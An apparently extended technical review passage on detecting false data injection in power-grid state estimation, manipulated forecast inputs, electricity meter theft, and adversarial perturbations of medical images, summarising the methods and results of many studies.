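The readings travel to the control centre in messages, each with a header that gives the sender, recipient and type, and a payload that holds the reading. Hoque and colleagues tested how well attacks can be detected from the headers and timing alone, using real traffic in IEC 60870-5-104, a protocol for collecting readings and sending commands. They divided the recordings into 7,107 two-minute windows, of which 637 contained an attack, and trained a classifier on features of the traffic.

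The classifier's false-alarm rate was 2.4%, or about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift. It flagged 98% of the windows in which an attacker blocked reports and 87% of those with replayed messages. Both attacks change the pattern of traffic. The classifier did much worse when the attacker mainly altered what the messages said. It flagged 35% of the windows in which an attacker intercepted and changed messages, 32% of those in which one device posed as another, and 11% of those with changed values.

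They also tried to detect unusual sequences of message types. None of the attacks introduced a new type, and only the interception attack made the sequence noticeably more surprising than normal.

A better model would not solve this problem. If an attacker changes a reading from 0.2 to 0.5 but leaves the header and timing unchanged, the features computed from the traffic are the same as they would be without the attack. Any model using only these features, however complex, must give both cases the same score. Its detection rate on such changes therefore equals its false-alarm rate at every threshold. The 35% for interception is consistent with this, because an intruder who relays messages may also disturb their timing.

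Adding the payload to the input would give the detector the false value, but a reading of 0.5 can be normal. The detector would still need something to compare it with, such as the other readings and the equations that connect them.

Hoque and colleagues tested that combination in the 14-bus experiment described earlier, where residuals exposed crude false values but not stealthy ones. Their results also cover traffic features alone and attacks that disrupt the simulated traffic, all at a false-alarm rate of about 6%.

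| Input to the classifier | Disrupted traffic | Crude false values | Stealthy false values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic features | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Residuals | 6% | 99% | 7% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% |

Each simulated attack affected only certain inputs by design, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of performance on real traffic. The 6% and 7% are more informative because they follow from the argument about identical inputs. A stealthy injection changes neither the traffic features nor any entry of the residual, so every snapshot view in this comparison misses it. It does change the estimated state, which the operating-state test uses but none of the three classifiers received.

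### False data with too little noise

The machine-generated false readings described earlier contain too little meter noise, so their residuals are unusually small. Liu and colleagues, in their study of noise-deficiency signatures, traced this to the attackers' training method, which minimises the squared difference between a neural network's output and real measurements. The network does this best by outputting the average of the possible readings for a given input. Random meter errors average out to zero, so the output lacks the noise found in real readings.

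The chi-square value $J(\hat{x})$ should be close to the number of spare measurements. The 14-bus network had 68 measurements and 27 unknowns, which leaves 41 spare. Its median value was 40.2 in normal operation and fell to between 1.9 and 10.0 under the three attacks tested. On the 118-bus network, the median fell from about 355 to 16 or less.

The proposed detector is a small change to the standard test. It flags a snapshot if $J(\hat{x})$ is above the 97.5th percentile of normal values or below the 2.5th, which means outside a range of about 25 to 60 on the 14-bus grid. It needs no examples of attacks and takes less than a microsecond once the estimator has run. It caught 89–93% of the attacks on the 14-bus grid and 99% on the 118-bus grid, with false-alarm rates of about 4%.

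General-purpose anomaly detectors did badly on the same residuals. An isolation forest flagged at most 0.5% of the attacked snapshots, and two other detectors flagged at most 6%. These detectors pick out points far from the bulk of the data, but a residual that is too small lies near the middle.

An attacker might try to stop training early, before the network removes too much noise. Liu and colleagues followed two of the attacks through training on the 14-bus grid and found no stage at which most of the false data escaped both tests. Whenever the standard test flagged no more than 6% of the false data, the two-sided test flagged at least 73%.

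Detection of one of the attacks fell to 70–88% when the meter noise was not normally distributed or when the errors of different meters were correlated. Correlated errors gave the lowest detection rate, and they seem plausible on a real grid, where several readings may depend on one instrument. A classifier trained on the full residual, with 100 labelled examples each of normal and attacked data, recovered nearly all of the lost detections but raised false alarms on 6–10% of normal snapshots.

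Neither version would catch the exact injection $a = h(x_a)-h(x)$, because the attacker adds a calculated change to genuine readings, so the noise in them remains. Liu and colleagues also did not address attackers who deliberately put noise back, leaving that for later work.

### When the grid's layout changes

Operators often switch lines in and out of service, and each switch redistributes the power flows. A detector trained on raw measurements may then receive data unlike anything it was trained on. In a second paper, *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) showed why $J(\hat{x})$, which they call the residual energy, is less affected by switching.

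Let $\nu = m-n$ be the number of spare measurements. With normal noise, the average of $J$ is $\nu$ for any layout. For the attack, measure the errors in the generated data relative to the meters' typical errors. If their variance is at most $c$ in every direction, with $c$ below 1, and the square of their systematic part is at most $b$, then the average of $J$ under attack is at most $c\nu+b$. The averages therefore differ by at least

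$$(1-c)\,\nu-b$$

With 41 spare measurements, $c=0.2$ and $b=2$, the gap would be at least 30.8. The formula contains nothing about which lines are in service.

The limits on $c$ and $b$ are assumptions about how closely the attacker's network fits the data and how much noise it removes. The experiments did not measure either. A gap between averages also does not guarantee a high detection rate, because the two sets of values could overlap.

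In the simulations, the values of $J$ for normal and attacked snapshots overlapped very little. Liu, Wu and Liu used networks of 14, 39, 57 and 118 buses, each with its original layout and three others made by adding or removing lines. They trained a small neural network to classify snapshots from $J$ alone in one layout, then tested it in the others without retraining. The average F1 scores in the new layouts were 0.994, 0.996, 0.999 and 0.986, from the smallest network to the largest. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, and a perfect score is 1. The test sets held as many attacked snapshots as normal ones, so precision was far higher than it would be on a working grid.

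A similar classifier trained on raw measurements from the 14-bus network scored 0.75 in the layout it was trained on and zero in the others. One trained on the full list of residuals also transferred poorly, scoring 0.98 in its training layout and between 0.002 and 0.441 in the others. The single number $J$ transfers better because it omits layout-specific details.

The attacks could do real harm despite their small residuals. On the most affected line of the 14-bus network, the median error in the estimated flow was 4.9 megawatts, about 16% of the flow, compared with 0.3 megawatts in normal operation.

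A version of the test that needs no attack examples also did much worse when meter noise was correlated, scoring 0.64, compared with about 0.96 when the noise was independent.

### Small injections along weak directions

Some errors in the estimated state barely affect the readings. Suppose two closely connected buses join the rest of the grid through one line with a reactance of 10. Shifting both of their angles by 0.05 changes the flow on that line by only 0.005, which could pass for meter noise. In *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (2026), Li, Xiao and colleagues designed a detector for injections that cause such errors.

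It learns the relations between the meters from past data, without needing the matrix $H$:

1. Collect a window of snapshots. Divide each snapshot by its overall size, and subtract the average snapshot.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition, which sorts the directions in the data by strength.
3. Set aside as many of the strongest directions as there are unknown angles. Normal readings should have little except noise in the remaining directions.
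4. Score each snapshot by the size of its part in those remaining directions, and flag it if the score passes a threshold chosen from the distribution of scores in the window.

The first step, null-space alignment, gives the method its name. Analysts usually rescale each meter's readings separately, by their own standard deviation. Li and colleagues instead rescale a whole snapshot by one number, so that a relation such as "the first reading plus the third equals the second" still holds. In their comparisons, the detector worked over a wider range of noise levels and attack sizes with this step than without it, particularly on the larger networks. Separate rescaling would preserve such a relation with different coefficients, so the benefit must come from better handling of noise in practice.

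The simulations covered grids of 14, 30, 57 and 118 buses and used load profiles from a utility in Pittsburgh. The test attack moved the estimated state by more than 5% while the residual stayed very small. The new detector's score rose clearly during the attack on all four grids. An isolation forest missed the attack on every grid. Two detectors based on neural networks for sequences did about as well as the new detector on the 14-bus grid but raised false alarms on the larger ones. The result also held under the nonlinear model, although the scores fluctuated more.

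The detector worked with meter noise of up to about 0.01 units, which Li and colleagues consider typical of phasor measurement units. It also tolerated some missing data. Its F1 score fell by less than 0.2 when data were missing from up to five meters on the 14-bus network, or up to 134 on the 118-bus network. With data missing from ten meters on the smaller network, the score averaged slightly below 0.71.

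These results call for caution, partly because the method relies on the attacker making mistakes. An injection built from the exact $H$ has no component in the remaining directions. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker who learns the grid from noisy records will make some mistakes, and needs a more accurate picture of the grid than the defender does. The threshold rule is also designed to split scores into two groups, so in a window with no attack it would presumably still put some normal snapshots in the upper group.

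The danger from these attacks is uncertain too. If every line has a meter, an error that barely changes the readings barely changes the estimated flows either. The error would matter more on lines without meters, or to software that uses the angles directly. In the 14-bus simulations, the attack's effect on the state was largest when about half of the meters were missing.

### Changing the grid or the detector

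All of these methods depend on an attack leaving a trace. A moving-target defence instead changes something the attacker needs to know about the grid. Operators can do this physically by adjusting the reactance of lines with D-FACTS (distributed flexible AC transmission system) devices. This changes $H$, so an injection calculated from the old values may no longer be consistent with it.

In the triangle, the stealthy injection added 0.3 to the readings on lines 1–3 and 2–3. Suppose the operator has since raised the reactance of line 1–3 from 1 to 1.2. The readings must now satisfy $z_{12}+z_{23}=1.2\,z_{13}$, but the injection adds 0.3 to the left side and 0.36 to the right. With meters that typically err by 0.01, this mismatch contributes about 10.5 to the chi-square value, above the threshold of 6.6. If the operator had raised the reactance to only 1.1, the mismatch would contribute 2.8,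 and the injection would probably pass. Changing line 1–2 would not help detect this injection, because the attacker did not alter that line's reading. The operator therefore has to change the right lines by a large enough amount, and each change moves the grid away from its lowest-cost operation.

*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) combines this with a changing set of detection models. It considers an attacker who adds an adversarial perturbation to a stealthy injection. The perturbation also satisfies the grid's equations, so both the residual test and a neural-network detector miss the false data.

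The set starts with one neural network trained to recognise stealthy injections. Ten copies of it, each with random changes to the parameters, are retrained on different attack data, and some are also trained on adversarial examples. The copies then classify each input by majority vote. A perturbation computed for the original network may fool a few of the copies but is less likely to fool most of them. The operator replaces the whole set from time to time.

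The table compares the options on the 14-bus network under the linear model. The size of a reactance change is the smallest angle between the set of readings that is consistent before the change and the set that is consistent after it.

| Defence | Detection rate | Time to prepare the models | Extra dispatch cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models, six trained on adversarial examples | 94.2% | 3,832 s | none |
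| Reactance change of 0.4 with the residual test | over 99% | none | 1.6% |
| Reactance change of 0.4 with one retrained model | over 99% | 19 s | 1.6% |
| Reactance change of 0.35 with ten models | over 99% | 1,092 s | 0.96% |
| Reactance change of 0.15 with ten models, one trained on adversarial examples | over 99% | 1,551 s | 0.1% |

The set of models alone flagged at most 94.2% of adversarial injections, a share that Chen and colleagues call accuracy. Adding a small reactance change raised the share above 99% and increased dispatch costs by 0.1%. Without the models, the same change and the residual test exposed only 9% of the adversarial injections on the 14-bus grid, 2% on the 30-bus grid and 5% on the 118-bus grid.

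The operator can plan the next reactance setting and train the models for it while the current ones are still in use, which makes the preparation time less of a burden. Checking a snapshot with all ten models took about a ten-thousandth of a second. The cost figures cover only dispatch, on the assumption that the grid already has the devices that adjust reactance. In the 14-bus tests, seven lines had such a device.

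The attacker in these tests knew the original reactances and neural network but not their replacements. The settings therefore have to change faster than an attacker can learn them, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier estimates that a change every few hours is enough.

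## How are manipulated forecast inputs and meter readings detected?

A transmission line reading can be checked against the readings around it, because the same power flows past several meters. There is much less to check forecast inputs and household readings against. No equation determines tomorrow's noon temperature in Zurich, and an honest forecast can be off by a few degrees, so a false value that far off does not stand out. The only equation linking household meters on one street is the power balance of the line that supplies them, and one family's use is a poor guide to its neighbours'. A home's normal use also varies widely, and may double when someone buys an electric car or drop to almost nothing during a holiday.

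### From a false temperature to a power cut

Grid operators use a demand forecast to decide a day ahead which large generators to run. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) made what they believe was the first study of the security of such forecasts. They trained three neural networks on Swiss demand and weather data from 2015 to 2017. The average error was 1.5–1.7% with true inputs and 9–13% when they altered the temperatures by up to 4°F (about 2°C). The attacker did not know the model's parameters but either had a copy of its training data or could query the model.

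The researchers then used the false forecasts to run a simulated power system with seven generators. In one example, a low forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500-megawatt generator off, and midday demand exceeded the forecast by more than 1,000 megawatts. The required reserve was only 3% of forecast demand, or less than 300 megawatts, so the operator had to cut off some customers. Over ten simulated weeks, the operator had to cut off customers on 27–31% of days.

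A real grid would probably suffer fewer power cuts than the simulated one. The simulated operator could not import power or start another generator during the day, and nobody looked at the forecast before using it. Experienced staff might well question a forecast 10% below normal.

Forecast errors matter more after a blackout, when operators reconnect customers in stages and each stage needs enough generation for the load that returns. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, simulated such a restoration on a 123-bus local network split into four microgrids, sections that each run on their own power sources. They altered weather inputs to the load forecasts, planned the restoration from the false forecasts and checked each stage against the actual loads. Three of the four microgrids had a stage that could not go ahead as planned.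 In the worst case, changing four entries in the weather input left 81% of the microgrid's load without power. In the other two, 22% and 1% of the load was not restored.

In one failed run on the worst-hit microgrid, the planned and actual loads differed by only 22 kilowatts in about 2,800, or less than 1%. Ordinary forecast errors are often larger. Chao and colleagues assumed that the forecast would be accurate without an attack, so they did not test how often ordinary errors would make the same plans fail. The result therefore reflects small reserves as much as the attack. They recommend keeping more flexible generation free for the later stages, which would help with both attacks and ordinary errors.

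### Checking the weather feed

An operator can compare the weather feed with one from a second service and flag unusually large differences. This should work best against an attacker who alters one feed on its way to the operator. But if the two services normally differ by three or four degrees, a false shift of that size would not be flagged. Chen, Tan and Zhang did not measure how many attacks such a comparison would catch, and neither did Chao and colleagues.

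A second service also offers little protection if both services start from the same false observations. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) describes how an attacker could alter data at weather stations or at a poorly secured data provider. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) tested statistical checks against small changes to the observations that enter an AI weather model. The checks detected about 3% of attacks that fabricated extreme winds or temperatures, and 0.2% of those that fabricated extreme precipitation. Weather services screen their data for natural noise and faults rather than tampering, and they don't know the normal size of these errors precisely enough to notice a small manipulation.

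### Checking the demand history

Forecasting models also use past demand, which an attacker could alter instead of the weather data. Researchers have tested detection of these changes more thoroughly than detection of altered weather data, mostly with time-series large language models. These are large pre-trained networks that can forecast a new series with little or no further training.

One check raises an alarm when a reading falls outside the forecast interval, the range the model predicts for the next reading. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the version built into the commercial model TimeGPT on three electricity datasets under two kinds of attack. Its F1 score never exceeded 0.32. Half of the test inputs were attacks, so a detector that flagged every input would have scored 0.67. TimeGPT's check probably scored low because small changes spread over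 many readings can leave each reading inside its interval.

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, instead check whether forecasts from shortened versions of the input agree:

1. Take a window of past readings, for example 480 hours, and split it into the odd and the even hours.
2. Make a forecast from each half.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two forecasts, and flag the window if it falls below a threshold chosen from unaltered data.

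Both halves of a genuine series show the same daily cycle and trend, so their forecasts should be similar. An adversarial perturbation is computed for the full window and tends to affect the halves differently.

Across three forecasting models and three data sets, the method missed 0 to 8.7% of attacks and raised false alarms on 0 to 7.2% of unaltered windows. Each test had only about 65 to 135 unaltered windows. Ma and colleagues had chosen thresholds for a false-alarm rate of about 1%, so the actual rate can be several times the intended one. In one comparison, a threshold that flagged more windows reduced missed attacks from 8.7% to 2.9% but raised false alarms from 1.9% to 5.8%.

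About 30% of the missed attacks examined did not make the forecast worse. Others made it considerably worse, and one roughly tripled the error.

The method also detected at least 99% of white-box attacks on one of the models, TimesFM, with false alarms on 3.9% of unaltered windows. But these attackers knew only the forecasting model and did not try to make the shortened forecasts agree.

### Detect, Repair and Audit

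Shi and colleagues combine several checks in one system, which also tries to repair the inputs it rejects. The detector examines windows of 256 hourly readings:

1. It makes a forecast from the full window. It also forecasts the later part of the window from the earlier part, so that it can compare a forecast with readings that have already arrived.
2. Six agents, each a small trainable model, receive different evidence. One uses the date and time. Two use statistics of the two forecasts, such as their peaks and trends. Another two compare the second forecast with the actual readings, one by their errors and the other by measures of disorder.
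3. The sixth agent uses the forecasting model's own response to the window. If the response looks suspicious, the system smooths the window and tries again, and if necessary it also splits the window into odd and even hours.
4. Each agent outputs a probability of attack. A coordinating model combines these with the number of extra checks in step 3, and accepts or rejects the window.

Shi and colleagues trained the agents and the coordinator together with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase a numerical reward. The reward rose when the system avoided forecast errors and fell with missed attacks, false alarms and delay.

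The repair step uses a wavelet transform, which separates a series into a slow trend and several layers of finer detail. It shrinks each detail value $d$ towards zero by a threshold $\lambda$:

$$d'=\mathrm{sign}(d)\,\max(|d|-\lambda,\;0)$$

With a threshold of 0.2, a detail of 0.1 becomes 0 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.3. The system finds the most similar clean window in the same customer's history and chooses the thresholds that bring the repaired series closest to it. If no past window is similar enough, it skips the repair and uses a persistence forecast, which assumes that recent demand will continue.

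The data were hourly demand for U.S. regions, national figures for Romania, and records from individual electricity customers. One attack method queried the forecasting model to find harmful changes, and the other generated realistic anomalies. The table gives F1 scores for detection and the error in the attacked input before and after repair.

| Data and attack | Best version, F1 | Lowest of four versions, F1 | TimeGPT, F1 | Input error before repair | Input error after repair |
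|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US regions, queries | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 2.42 | 1.58 |
| Romania, queries | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 2.52 | 1.64 |
| Customers, queries | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 519,363 | 203,884 |
| US regions, anomalies | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 11.54 | 1.92 |
| Romania, anomalies | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 9.52 | 1.77 |
| Customers, anomalies | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 144 | 88 |

The detection scores are high, but the comparison with TimeGPT is uneven because the new detector was trained on labelled examples made by the same two attack methods as the test data, while TimeGPT's check had no such training. Results could be quite different for another kind of attack. Shi and colleagues also report no attack designed to evade the detector, although their threat model includes an attacker who knows how it works.

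Most of the performance seems to come from the evidence the agents receive. An ordinary neural network trained on the same evidence, without reinforcement learning, detected 94.8% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3.4%, compared with 96.2% and 2.2% for the best reinforcement-learning version.

The repair results are weaker than the percentages suggest. The largest improvement, 83%, reduced the input error from 11.54 to 1.92. On this scale, an error of 1 is what one would get by replacing every reading with the window's true average. All six repaired inputs were therefore further from the truth than a flat line. (The enormous errors for individual customers probably come from windows in which demand hardly changed, because the formula divides by the variation in the true readings.)

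Repairing the inputs brought the forecasts closer to those from clean inputs. The error fell by 39–89% for one forecasting model, TimeLLM, but by only 9–45% for another, TimesFM. In a separate test, repair made the forecast noticeably worse for 2.1% of the windows it changed. During rare events, when operators most need a good forecast, this share rose to 9.7%, and the system found a usable past window in only 55% of cases.

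Detection and repair took 8 milliseconds on average and at most 14.5, within the 16-millisecond limit that a standard sets for substation messages. This speed matters little for a forecast based on hourly readings.

The audit part uses a general-purpose AI agent, Claude Code, to read logs from grid devices and cite the entries that suggest an attack. A person then reviews its report. Shi and colleagues tested the agent on a simulated grid with 18 periods of attack and 180 normal ones. Given a list of the four possible attack types and some labelled examples, it found 14 of the attacks and raised five false alerts over 30 days. A set of fixed rules found 11 attacks and raised eight false alerts. The agent found all seven attacks that used malicious commands but only two of the four in which an intruder gradually falsified measurements. The system restricts the agent's conclusions to the listed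 types, so an attack of any other type would not appear in its report.

Ma et al. and Shi et al. both added their own attacks to recorded data, so neither study is a field trial. They altered past readings rather than weather forecasts, so their detection rates do not apply to the false temperatures in the Swiss study.

### Balancing a feeder against its meters

A feeder is a line that carries power from a substation to a group of customers. If the substation has its own meter, the operator can compare it with the household meters:

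$$P_{\text{feeder}}=\sum_i p_i+P_{\text{loss}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the power drawn by home $i$, which is negative if its solar panels are exporting, and $P_{\text{loss}}$ is the power lost in the wires. If 100 homes each draw 1 kilowatt and the losses are 4 kilowatts, the substation meter reads 104 kilowatts. If one home falsely reports zero, the household readings add up to 99, and the gap between that total and the substation reading grows from 4 kilowatts to 5. The operator can notice this only if they know the losses to within a kilowatt. The gap does not identify the home, and two false readings that cancel each other do not change the gap.

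*Federated Learning Forecasting for Strengthening Grid Reliability and Enabling Markets for Resilience* (2024) makes a related comparison between the power a feeder imports and the sum of the forecasts for its homes. It also looks for homes with unusually large forecast errors, which could help locate the problem. However, the method targets attacks that disconnect equipment, whereas a falsified reading would not change the feeder's actual import.

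### Electricity theft

Some customers tamper with their meters to lower their bills. A detector can learn a customer's normal profile from past readings, such as the 48 half-hourly values in each day, and flag new readings that differ greatly from its forecast or from the usual pattern. *A Review of Cyber-Physical Attacks and Counter Defense Mechanisms for Advanced Metering Infrastructure* (2018) notes that simple forecasting models work poorly for this because most customers' habits change over time. In one evaluation it describes, additional checks on the mean and variance of the readings reduced theft by about 78%. A customer who has stolen power since the meter's first day would presumably be harder to catch, because the learned profile would include the theft.

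Other detectors learn to tell days of honest reporting from days of fraud, which requires examples of both. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Electricity Theft Detection with Dynamic Billing and Load Monitoring* (2020) used readings from 200 meters in an Irish trial. The customers were all honest, so the researchers created the theft data by altering the meter readings. One alteration kept the day's total the same but moved some of the recorded use to cheaper hours. A daily feeder balance would miss this, but a half-hourly one might detect it.

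The meter in a home with solar panels may record only the difference between consumption and generation, so outside data can help detect false readings. Badr, Ibrahem and Mahmoud (2020), in *Detection of False-Reading Attacks in the AMI Net-Metering System*, add sunlight and temperature data from trusted sources to the meter readings. A customer who falsifies the readings can't alter this data, so a report of strong generation on a dark day is suspicious. They report a high detection rate and few false alarms.

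A thief may also shape the false readings to escape the detector. Agah and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which a neural network generated low readings that theft detectors accepted as normal, and a 2024 study with the same aim. Their review gives no detection or false-alarm rates for either, so it does not show how well the detectors still worked. The 2018 review had already criticised theft detectors for ignoring how thieves would behave and for relying on predefined sets of attack examples.

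Tests on simulated theft also leave the false-alarm rate in real use uncertain. A family that moves out or installs a more efficient heater can cause the same drop in metered consumption as tampering. To measure the false-alarm rate, a utility would have to inspect the flagged homes and a random sample of the others, to find thefts the detector missed.

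## How are altered medical images detected?

Altering a medical image can leave traces in its pixel values or in the downstream model's response to them. An image contains far more numbers than a day of meter readings, but no equation links the pixels of an X-ray in the way that a power balance links the meters on a feeder.

An adversarial perturbation typically makes tiny changes to many pixels, which together have a large effect inside the model. Adding a false tumour, a form of content tampering, changes one part of the scan a lot but may leave the model's response looking normal, so a detector has to look for signs of editing in the image itself.

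### Scores from the model's internal features

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, called features, and the last layer turns the features into a diagnosis. A detector can take the features $f(x)$ of a new image $x$ from a late layer and compare them with those of ordinary images.

Kernel density measures how crowded the neighbourhood of $f(x)$ is:

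$$\mathrm{KD}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x'\in X_k}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $X_k$ is the set of training images from the class that the model predicts for $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly an image's contribution decreases with distance. If $\sigma$ is 1, a training image at a distance of 0.5 adds 0.78 to the sum, and one at a distance of 3 adds about 0.0001. If the model calls a scan healthy but hardly any healthy training scans have similar features, the density is low and the scan is suspect.

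Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) looks at how the distances to the nearest neighbours grow:

$$\mathrm{LID}(x)=-\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{r_i}{r_n}\right)^{-1}$$

where $r_i$ is the distance from $f(x)$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour. Neighbours strung out along a line might lie at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives an LID of about 1.7. If the neighbours spread out in many directions, most of them are almost as far away as the furthest one. Distances of 3.4, 3.7, 3.9 and 4 give an LID of about 15. Perturbed images tend to have higher values, probably because the perturbation pushes the features in directions in which normal images hardly vary. The detector calculates an LID at every layer, and a simple classifier combines them.

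The Mahalanobis distance compares the features with the average for each class and allows for the way features vary together. Its square is

$$D^2(x)=\min_k\,(f(x)-\mu_k)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_k)$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average feature list for class $k$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which ones rise and fall together. Take two features with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An image in which both are 1 above average scores about 1.05. If one is 1 above average and the other 1 below, the score is 20, even though the ordinary distance from the average is the same.

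### The 2019 finding that perturbations were easy to detect

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) tested two of these scores on three models, one each for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up images of the skin. They used four white-box attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the perturbation in a single step, and the other three refine it over many steps.

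The three stepwise attacks reduced the models' accuracy from 88–94% to below 1% without changing any pixel by more than 1/255 of its range, or one step on a scale of 256 grey levels. Attacks on models for ordinary photographs often needed changes more than eight times as large.

Detection was also easy. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC over the four attacks. Two of the detectors learned to classify the 128 features of a late layer directly, either unchanged or coarsely rounded, without using a density or dimensionality score.

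| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.94–1.00 | 0.78–0.97 | 0.65–0.96 |
| Features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Rounded features | 0.99–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 | 0.87–0.95 |

On ordinary photographs, the established detectors often had an AUC below 0.80 against some of the same attacks. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the fairly simple patterns that a network trained on medical images seems to learn. Only a small part of its feature map is active for an unaltered image, so a perturbation stands out when it activates other parts. Maps of the regions that most influenced the network's output also changed. In a perturbed medical image, the most influential region moved from the lesion to areas unrelated to the disease, whereas in a perturbed photograph of a cat it moved only from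 the ear to the face.

The near-perfect scores need some qualification. The skin test used only 107 images, before perturbation, and the detectors had trained on perturbed examples. In a further experiment, a detector trained on one attack and tested on the other three scored an AUC of 1.00 every time, but the training and test sets came from the same underlying images. This shows that the detector could recognise a new attack on familiar images, which is easier than recognising one on a new patient.

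Ma and colleagues also expected that attacks designed around the diseased region could produce features much closer to normal, which only adaptive tests can confirm or rule out.

### How small a perturbation can a detector find?

Smaller perturbations are harder to detect. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (2023), Joel, Avesta and colleagues varied the size of the perturbation on chest CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. They trained five detectors on perturbed images and measured accuracy on equal numbers of perturbed and unaltered images, so guessing would score 50%.

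At a maximum change of 0.004, almost the same as the earlier 1/255, a neural network called ResNet was the best detector on CT images and mammograms. It classified 99–100% of those images correctly, depending on the attack, but only 73–90% of the MRI images. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 59–67% on mammograms. Doubling the maximum change to 0.008 usually improved detection. In one case, a stepwise attack on MRI images, the random forest's accuracy rose from 71% to 98%.

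Training a detector on smaller perturbations made it better at finding small ones. But when the training perturbations were too small, the detector could not learn to tell altered images from unaltered ones.

Joel and colleagues argue that the missed attacks matter less, because a small perturbation is also less likely to change the diagnosis. This was true of their models but may not hold for others. In the chest X-ray tests by Ma and colleagues, all three stepwise attacks reduced accuracy from 94% to below 2% with a change of only 0.3/255, less than a third of 0.004.

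The 2023 study also compared detection with adversarial training, which trains the classification model on perturbed images to make it more robust. Half of the test images were perturbed, and without a defence the models classified about 50% of the images correctly. Removing the images that the detector flagged raised this to 76% for both CT and mammograms, about the same as without an attack. For MRI, accuracy was only 74% with detection but 88% with adversarial training. Using both methods worked best for CT, but for mammograms and MRI it was less accurate than the better single method.

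### Testing whether a prediction is stable

A detector can also check the model's output and ignore its internal features. The simplification check mentioned earlier, known as feature squeezing, scores an image by how much the prediction changes:

$$S(x)=\max_s\,\lVert p(x)-p(s(x))\rVert_1$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities the model gives to the possible diagnoses, $s$ is one of the simplifications, such as fewer grey levels or a slight blur, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. If the probability of a tumour drops from 0.9 to 0.2, the probability of no tumour rises from 0.1 to 0.8, and the score is 1.4. A drop from 0.9 to 0.86 gives a score of 0.08.

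Reducing 256 grey levels to 16 rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 17. If an attacker raises a pixel from 119 to 120, rounding returns it to 119 and removes the change. But a pixel raised from 127 to 128 rounds to 136 instead of 119, which makes the change larger. The method relies on the first case being much more common. In medical images, an early tumour may differ from the tissue around it by only a few grey levels, so coarse rounding could remove a true finding and cause a false alarm.

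Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, add random noise to the image instead. Their test has four steps:

1. Record the probability $p(x)$ that the model gives to its predicted class.
2. Add a different random noise pattern $\eta_i$ to the image eight times. The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 3% of the pixel range.
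3. Calculate how much the probability of that class falls each time, and take the median, $d(x)=\operatorname{median}_i\,[\,p(x)-p(x+\eta_i)\,]$.
4. Flag the image if $d(x)$ is above a threshold, normally twice the standard deviation of the same differences for unaltered images.

The attacker chose the perturbation to push the model in a particular direction. Random noise does not push consistently in any direction, so it usually has little effect on a confident diagnosis of an unaltered image, but it can disrupt a precisely computed perturbation. In the experiments, adding noise to a perturbed image usually restored the diagnosis from before the attack.

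They tested three neural networks on chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia, brain MRI scans with and without tumours, and images of healthy and diseased retinas. They attacked the networks with FGSM and three stepwise methods. Over all combinations, the test detected 94.8% of perturbed images, with a false-alarm rate of 3.0%. The table gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate, averaged over the four attacks.

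| Network | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1% / 2.5% | 97.9% / 2.2% | 93.0% / 4.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3% / 3.7% | 98.1% / 1.8% | 93.7% / 4.4% |
| ViT-B16 | 92.2% / 4.0% | 94.1% / 2.2% | 89.0% / 2.3% |

These rates exclude images that the model misclassified before the attack and attacks that failed to change the diagnosis. FGSM failed on 29% of images. In a separate chest X-ray test with ResNet50V2, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska kept all 624 test images and the failed attacks, and set the threshold by hand. The detection rate was 86.1% and the false-alarm rate was 3.0%. When they excluded only the images the model had originally misclassified, the detection rate was 93.8%.

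Which figure matters depends on the hospital's goal. A failed attack doesn't produce a wrong diagnosis, so missing it does no immediate harm to the patient. But a hospital that wants to know whether someone is altering its images would also want to catch failed attacks, so the lower figures are more relevant to it.

The attacks also stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed. This leaves a perturbed image close to the boundary between the two classes, where a little noise can move it back across. The detection rate could be lower for attacks that move the image further past the boundary. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim that nobody can design an adaptive attack against their method, but they did not try one.

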